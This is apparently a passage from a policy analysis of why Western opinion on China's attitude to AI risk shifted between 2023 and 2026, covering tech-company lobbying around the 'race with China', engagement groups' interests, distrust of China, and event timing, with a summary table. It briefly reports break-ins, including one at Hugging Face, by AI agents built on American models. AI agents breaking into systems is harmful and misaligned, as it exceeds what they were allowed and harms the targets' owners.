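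The omissions could also mislead Western readers. Amodei warned about what AI might do by itself and about what the Chinese government might do with it. A version without the second warning leaves only the danger that Chinese and Western writers can both discuss freely, so a Westerner who read it might think the two sides agreed more than they do.

Some Chinese writers have gone beyond summarising. In *ChinAI Newsletter 14*, Ding translated a long essay on the risks of superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Ding considered the essay an important contribution and called Zhao "the Bostrom of China". He had not known of Zhao before, even though he followed Chinese debates on AI more closely than almost any other Westerner. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, assessed several scientific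 proposals for making superintelligence safe. Yang noted that many consider one of them, the "scientist AI", too idealistic, and judged that "superalignment", the attempt to keep systems cleverer than people aligned with human aims, had a more solid logical basis. Someone who assesses such proposals has probably thought about the danger more than someone who only translates them.

A random sample of Chinese articles about AI, including those that mention no Western writer, would show how common the concern is. Whether the concern still depends on Western texts is a separate question. The clearest sign of independence would be if a Chinese laboratory discovered a loss-of-control risk that Western researchers had not described, and a Chinese developer or regulator changed a product or rule because of it.

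## Evidence, politics and commercial interest as causes of each shift

Most of the evidence from China was weak and justified only slight changes in Western opinion. Yet some Western observers changed their minds considerably in 2023, and in 2025 Washington lost interest in Chinese concern about AI risk just as Chinese officials were saying more about it. Other causes must have contributed, most likely companies' desire for contracts or lighter regulation, some organisations' desire for dialogue with China, general distrust of the country, and fear of losing a technological lead.

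### How technology companies used the race with China

The fullest account of the companies' role is *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper of April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it to support the claim that Americans have come to believe a race is already under way. Liu, a journalist, based much of her article for Transformer on *When the Chips Are Down*. She describes how technology companies used the prospect of a Chinese victory to ask for public money, military contracts and freedom from regulation.

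The earliest of her main cases is Sam Altman's. In 2017 he reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in the New Yorker and discussed their article on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, when officials asked Altman for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

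The claim was therefore probably false, and the one official known to have checked it did not believe it. None of these accounts connects Altman's briefings with the congressional commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. The commission may have chosen the name independently, since the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for any large government programme.

In 2016, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was courting the Chinese government, he went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square. In 2018 he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned of a "real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies, and said the United States would fall behind them if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. According to his prepared notes, quoted in *Mutually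 Assured Deregulation* (2025), American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones.

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. Liu's article has no evidence of how legislators or the governor weighed the warning about China, so it does not show that the warning affected the result.

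OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration is her clearest case because it contains both the company's requests and its justification for them. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in support of every policy it proposed. Others made similar appeals that year. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race with China on Facebook and television.

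The AI Now Institute, an American research group, separately reached a similar conclusion. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that since the mid-2010s people with industry motives have been the main users of the arms-race idea, mostly to resist regulation. Its earlier *US-China AI Race* lists both the American defence establishment and the technology industry among the most vocal groups.

### Claims about a race and claims about risk

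These cases show a lot about how companies described China's ambitions, but none of Liu's four main cases includes a statement about whether Chinese scientists or leaders worry about a catastrophe. Altman's claim was about a secret project, and OpenAI's contrast between American AI "built on democratic principles" and autocratic Chinese AI was about values.

The argument made by Zuckerberg and the opponents of SB 1047 depended on China not restraining its own companies, and many listeners would take a country's refusal to regulate as a sign that it was not worried. In 2024 the opponents were roughly right about Chinese law, but the lack of a Chinese rule did not show what Chinese officials thought of the danger, just as the veto of SB 1047 did not show what Californians thought of it.

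Americans cited China both as an example of too much AI regulation and as an example of too little. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned against adopting China's regulations. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued against American rules, saying that China would obviously not impose any. Two examples don't prove a pattern, but they suggest that some speakers described China in a way that suited the position they already held on American law.

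The companies' campaign therefore probably affected Western views of China's attitude to risk indirectly, by giving people a reason to treat the question as settled or irrelevant.

### Companies that wanted opposite policies

Commercial interest explains fairly well which policy each company supported, but less well why so many officials believed in a race with China at all. Most companies agreed that there was a race, even though their interests differed, and disagreed about how to win it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) covered an event at which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed with controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology by selling others. Nvidia called the export controls "misguided".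 Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want the chips, while AMD and Nvidia make them.

Part of the explanation is that government officials had their own reasons. He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war" and found that the idea came largely from state actors and policy commentators who saw AI as a matter of national security. Their review also covers critics who say the idea serves technology companies and defence contractors. The chip controls are the best evidence for the security explanation, because neither Nvidia nor AMD would have chosen restrictions meant to cut Chinese companies off from its advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by Paul Triolo, describes how Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security in a 2022 speech, and how two years of these restrictions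 followed.

In her article, Liu also gives officials and researchers much of the credit for those controls. One she names is Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked for the national security commission that Eric Schmidt chaired. Some of the people who wanted to hold China back therefore took catastrophic risk more seriously than most of Washington did. They feared what China might do with powerful AI, and some also feared the AI itself.

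Liu accepts that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Even in one person, it can be hard to separate belief from financial interest. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. By the time of Liu's article, the fund was reportedly managing more than $1.5 billion. Aschenbrenner gains when other people accept his forecast, but he probably believes it too, since he has bet on it.

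Donors are not a reliable guide either, because one foundation has funded both people who promoted Biden's strategy of restricting China and people who criticise the story behind it. Liu discloses that the foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is the main funder of Transformer and also funds the centre where she works. Hashim, one of her co-authors, edits Transformer. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two of the research organisations that she thinks influenced the strategy.

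The effect of the companies' lobbying is the hardest thing to establish. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI were warning about China and winning contracts. Successful lobbying could explain the increase, but so could requests from generals who were already worried about China. Some of the companies' requests had little to do with deregulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted federal agencies to develop the ability to assess powerful AI systems quickly. The lobbying probably made a view that officials already held more prominent and more useful, but it is unlikely to have created that view alone.

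### What supporters of engagement had to gain

People who organise talks with China also benefit from findings that Chinese experts care about AI risk. A nonprofit that runs an unofficial dialogue has to persuade donors that the meetings are worth funding, and it needs Chinese permission to hold the next one in Beijing or Shanghai. Both would be harder if participants came home saying that their Chinese counterparts were indifferent to the risk. The British government had a similar interest in 2023.

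Such organisations can mislead their readers without inventing anything. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* relays a Chinese colleague's remark that his government was very concerned about AI's "social, cultural, and political impacts". The group adds that China's leaders appear more worried about governing AI than American politicians do, and are open to sharing what they have learned. One colleague's opinion is weak evidence for a claim about a country's leaders. "Political impacts" might also mean threats to the Party, and the remark, as relayed, does not mention a catastrophe.

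Critics of engagement also questioned motives, and went much further. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* suggested that Beijing was working through Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just held his panel with two Chinese experts. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A company with a stake in avoiding regulation funds Kelly's group. None of these interests shows whether Yi Zeng and Xue Lan were right about the danger, or how many people in China agree with them.

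One way to judge these assessments is to give more weight to findings that hurt the cause of whoever reports them. In 2024 Concordia AI, whose work depends on interest in Chinese AI safety, reported that China's top leaders showed no apparent focus on frontier safety. Scott Singer, who had urged Britain to engage with China, later concluded with two colleagues that Beijing backed its new safety association mainly because it wanted to take part in global affairs. On the other side of the debate, the commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI published findings that the United States was ahead. By this standard, the think-tank specialists' work deserves much more weight than the company submissions and summit speeches.

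### China's reputation in Europe and America

A company or a think tank can also find a receptive audience because people already distrust China. Breslin and Mattlin (2025), in *Bundling Threats*, cite Pew surveys in which negative views of China rose sharply between 2015 and 2020 in the United States and almost every European country surveyed. In many countries, opinion went from mostly favourable to overwhelmingly unfavourable within a few years. Views changed much less outside the industrialised democracies.

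The two political scientists were trying to explain the change in Europe. They identify four underlying causes:

- disappointment that trade and contact had not made China more open;
- the Party's tighter control under Xi Jinping, including in Xinjiang and Hong Kong;
- China's growing power relative to Europe's;
- the new confidence with which Chinese leaders said they wanted to change how the world works.

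Three events then brought these worries to the general public. Chinese companies bought many European businesses between 2015 and 2017, and governments began to treat the purchases as a security problem. The Covid-19 pandemic made people wonder what Chinese officials had concealed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine strengthened the belief that authoritarian states cannot be trusted.

Breslin and Mattlin also describe how the new view spread. They consider Trump perhaps the most important person in the process, because in his first term he made harsh public criticism of China respectable. Think tanks and groups of parliamentarians took up the criticism, and research funding followed. Together they made it harder to argue for a balanced view without arousing suspicion.

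Their argument about how people infer intentions is the part most relevant to AI. Once observers expect China to be a threat, they read its actions as signs of one, which then confirms their expectation. Europeans treated Chinese purchases as part of a state plan, although state companies made only about 12 per cent of China's investment in Europe in 2021. In the mid-2010s Chinese companies were investing in Western property, entertainment and sport. Anyone who inferred Beijing's aims from those investments would have concluded that it wanted them, but in 2016 and 2017 Beijing brought in rules to stop them.

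Reasoning about Chinese AI can be circular in the same way. An observer may dismiss an official's warning about loss of control as a trick and take silence as indifference, so that nothing ever counts as evidence of concern. Cheryl Chumley's 2019 column, which treated Chinese fears of an arms race as a pretence, is close to a pure example. Supporters of engagement can fall into the opposite habit of taking every warning as sincere and every missing rule as merely delayed.

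Breslin and Mattlin wrote mainly about investment and trade, so applying their argument to AI goes beyond their evidence. They insist that some Chinese threats are real, such as state-backed cyberattacks. Both work at European institutions, but their article appeared in a journal that Oxford University Press publishes on behalf of an institute at Tsinghua University. A critic of the engagement side would want to know this, though it is no reason to reject the argument.

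Distrust on this scale is a weak explanation for when opinion on AI changed. The reported rise in distrust came before ChatGPT, and so before all the shifts of 2023, 2025 and 2026. Distrust would also have made British ministers less willing to invite China in 2023, yet they did so. It does help explain why reassuring evidence had so little effect on many people, since those who start out very doubtful can reasonably remain so after several declarations.

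### The fear of losing the lead

Zilan Qian's explanation concerns how Americans see their own position more than how they see China. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should tighten its chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down comfortably. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the proposed policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

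She then disputed three arguments that China is catching up. The first is that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The second is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Most of it goes to industry, she wrote, and a company without enough advanced chips can't turn cheap power into a better model. The third is that China has more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and developers increasingly improve their models with specialised training material that Chinese companies still buy. In her view, people who make these arguments mistake ambitions for achievements and generalise from a few examples.

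If Qian is right, evidence of Chinese caution would not reassure Washington much, because Washington is worried about falling behind and no Chinese safety document addresses that. This fits the muted American response to the Chinese framework of September 2025, and Scott Bessent's warning about losing the race, made while he was preparing to negotiate with China.

There is a less psychological explanation for some of the same behaviour. Benchmarks may miss things, as people told each other after DeepSeek's success, and a government that wrongly believes it is far ahead could suffer more than one that wrongly believes it is not. Officials who want a larger lead than the figures seem to require might be allowing for error. Qian's evidence about motives comes from conversations and from the way people argue, so it can't show whether these officials are anxious or allowing for error. Her best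 point against the second explanation is that people who want a margin for error can usually say how large it should be.

Her argument is about capability, so it explains only part of the disagreement over China's attitude to risk. Some people on the other side of the debate make a mistake like the first one she describes when they treat a Chinese official's stated concern as though it were already a safety rule.

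### Britain, Europe and the United States after January 2025

After January 2025, British, European and American assessors could all read the same DeepSeek papers and Chinese safety documents. If their assessments still diverged, the public evidence cannot be the only cause.

British and American views diverged to some extent in early 2025. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) records a British discussion that included people from government and defence. Its sources were still being checked on 29 January, two days after DeepSeek had shaken the American stock market. Aspen Digital wrote that Britain could not outcompete China in technologies like AI and should avoid describing the relationship as an arms race. It also reported that participants suggested looking for a "common cause" with China, especially on AI safety. In the same weeks, David Sacks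 was citing DeepSeek as proof that Trump had been right to remove Biden's rules.

Later European publications questioned the idea of a race more directly. In December 2025, the sub-heading of the Financial Times' *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* called the idea of a decisive battle with China "part delusion, part lobbying tool for Silicon Valley". Späth (2026) subtitled *The Great AI Game*, his analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, "The Race That Isn't One". The essays in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, challenge the idea of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. By contrast, Trump still proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026 (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

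A difference in national position explains much of this. The British discussion began from the fact that Britain could not win an AI race. A country in that position loses little by denying that there is a race and may gain influence as a go-between. The American government had a lead to defend, and large companies that wanted help defending it. The Cambridge contributors listed by the Bennett School of Public Policy include Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the envoys for the Paris AI summit, whose work had depended on bringing rival governments together. The comparison suggests that interests influenced both sides, but it doesn't show which side judged China better.

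The test has other weaknesses. It mostly compares European institutes with American politicians, and institutes are usually more sceptical than politicians in any country. American officials may also have had secret intelligence that the Europeans lacked. People who start with different levels of trust in China can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same document.

A comparison by profession gives a clearer result. American and British specialists who worked from Chinese documents often agreed with each other more than with politicians at home. In written testimony for a House committee in April 2026, Chan repeated his argument that AGI was not Beijing's main aim. Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, had made a similar argument the year before. In Britain, Liz Truss and the Conservative MPs of the China Research Group sounded more like American hawks than like Ó hÉigeartaigh. One would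 expect this if specialists were responding to the Chinese evidence and politicians to domestic politics. The specialists often work together, though, so their agreement is not fully independent.

### Which came first

The order of events gives a further check. A Chinese document cannot have caused a change that happened before it came out.

Britain confirmed China's invitation in September 2023, before Xi announced his governance initiative and before China signed the Bletchley declaration. Ministers could therefore use the signature only to defend a decision they had already made. By contrast, Matt Sheehan made his case in August 2024, a month after the release of his main evidence, a clause from the Third Plenum.

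The American race argument of 2025 also predated the Chinese evidence that its supporters liked to cite, although DeepSeek's success made the argument more popular. Aschenbrenner had published in June 2024 and the congressional commission in November. On 18 January 2025 Axios reported, in an article quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that Biden's senior advisers had privately said they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. DeepSeek released R1 two days later. Trump revoked Biden's order the same day, but he had promised to do so during his campaign, so R1 could hardly have been the reason.

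The planned series of Trump–Xi meetings is the most likely reason that the administration, which had dismissed such fears, agreed in May 2026 to talk about them. Confidence in this explanation is only moderate, because Chinese officials may have said things in private that would change it. Around the beginning of May, Bessent responded to the Sanders panel by writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Transformer noted that within about a week The Wall Street Journal was reporting possible official talks with China, led by Bessent. Xi's clearest public warning about loss of control came in July, as did the break-in at Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI models. Both came too late to explain the May agreement, though the break-in may well have helped to shape the incident channel that followed in September.

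The table lists politicians and specialists separately where their views changed for different reasons. The last column gives the cause of each change in Western opinion, and a change with a poor cause may still have led to a correct view.

| Shift in the West | New Chinese evidence | Western events | Which came first | Main cause, and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: British ministers treat China as a necessary partner on AI safety | Xi's initiative; the Bletchley signature | ChatGPT; plans for a British summit | Western events | British politics and diplomacy; high |
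| 2023–24: some specialists conclude that concern has reached the leadership | Scientists' statements; the Third Plenum clause | The summits at Bletchley and in Seoul | Western events opened the subject, but the clause came before the fullest argument | Chinese evidence, though it was only suggestive; moderate |
| Early 2025: Washington concentrates on the race and loses interest in Chinese concern | DeepSeek's models, which showed capability only | The race essays and reports of 2024; Trump's return; lobbying | Western events, for the most part | American politics; high. How much the companies added is uncertain |
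| 2025: specialists conclude that China has different aims and ranks risks differently | The AI+ plan; the September safety framework | The American AI Action Plan; disputes over chip controls | Chinese evidence, for the main analysis of the framework | Chinese evidence; moderate |
| May 2026: the Trump administration agrees to official talks on AI | Little that American officials cited | The planned Trump–Xi meetings | Western events | Diplomacy; moderate |
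| Autumn 2026: opinion divides over a China that will talk but not slow down | Xi's July speech; Beijing's reply to Amodei; the September essay and risk report | Break-ins by American AI agents; Amodei's call to slow down | Neither, since each side was responding to the other | Chinese evidence and Western politics together; low |
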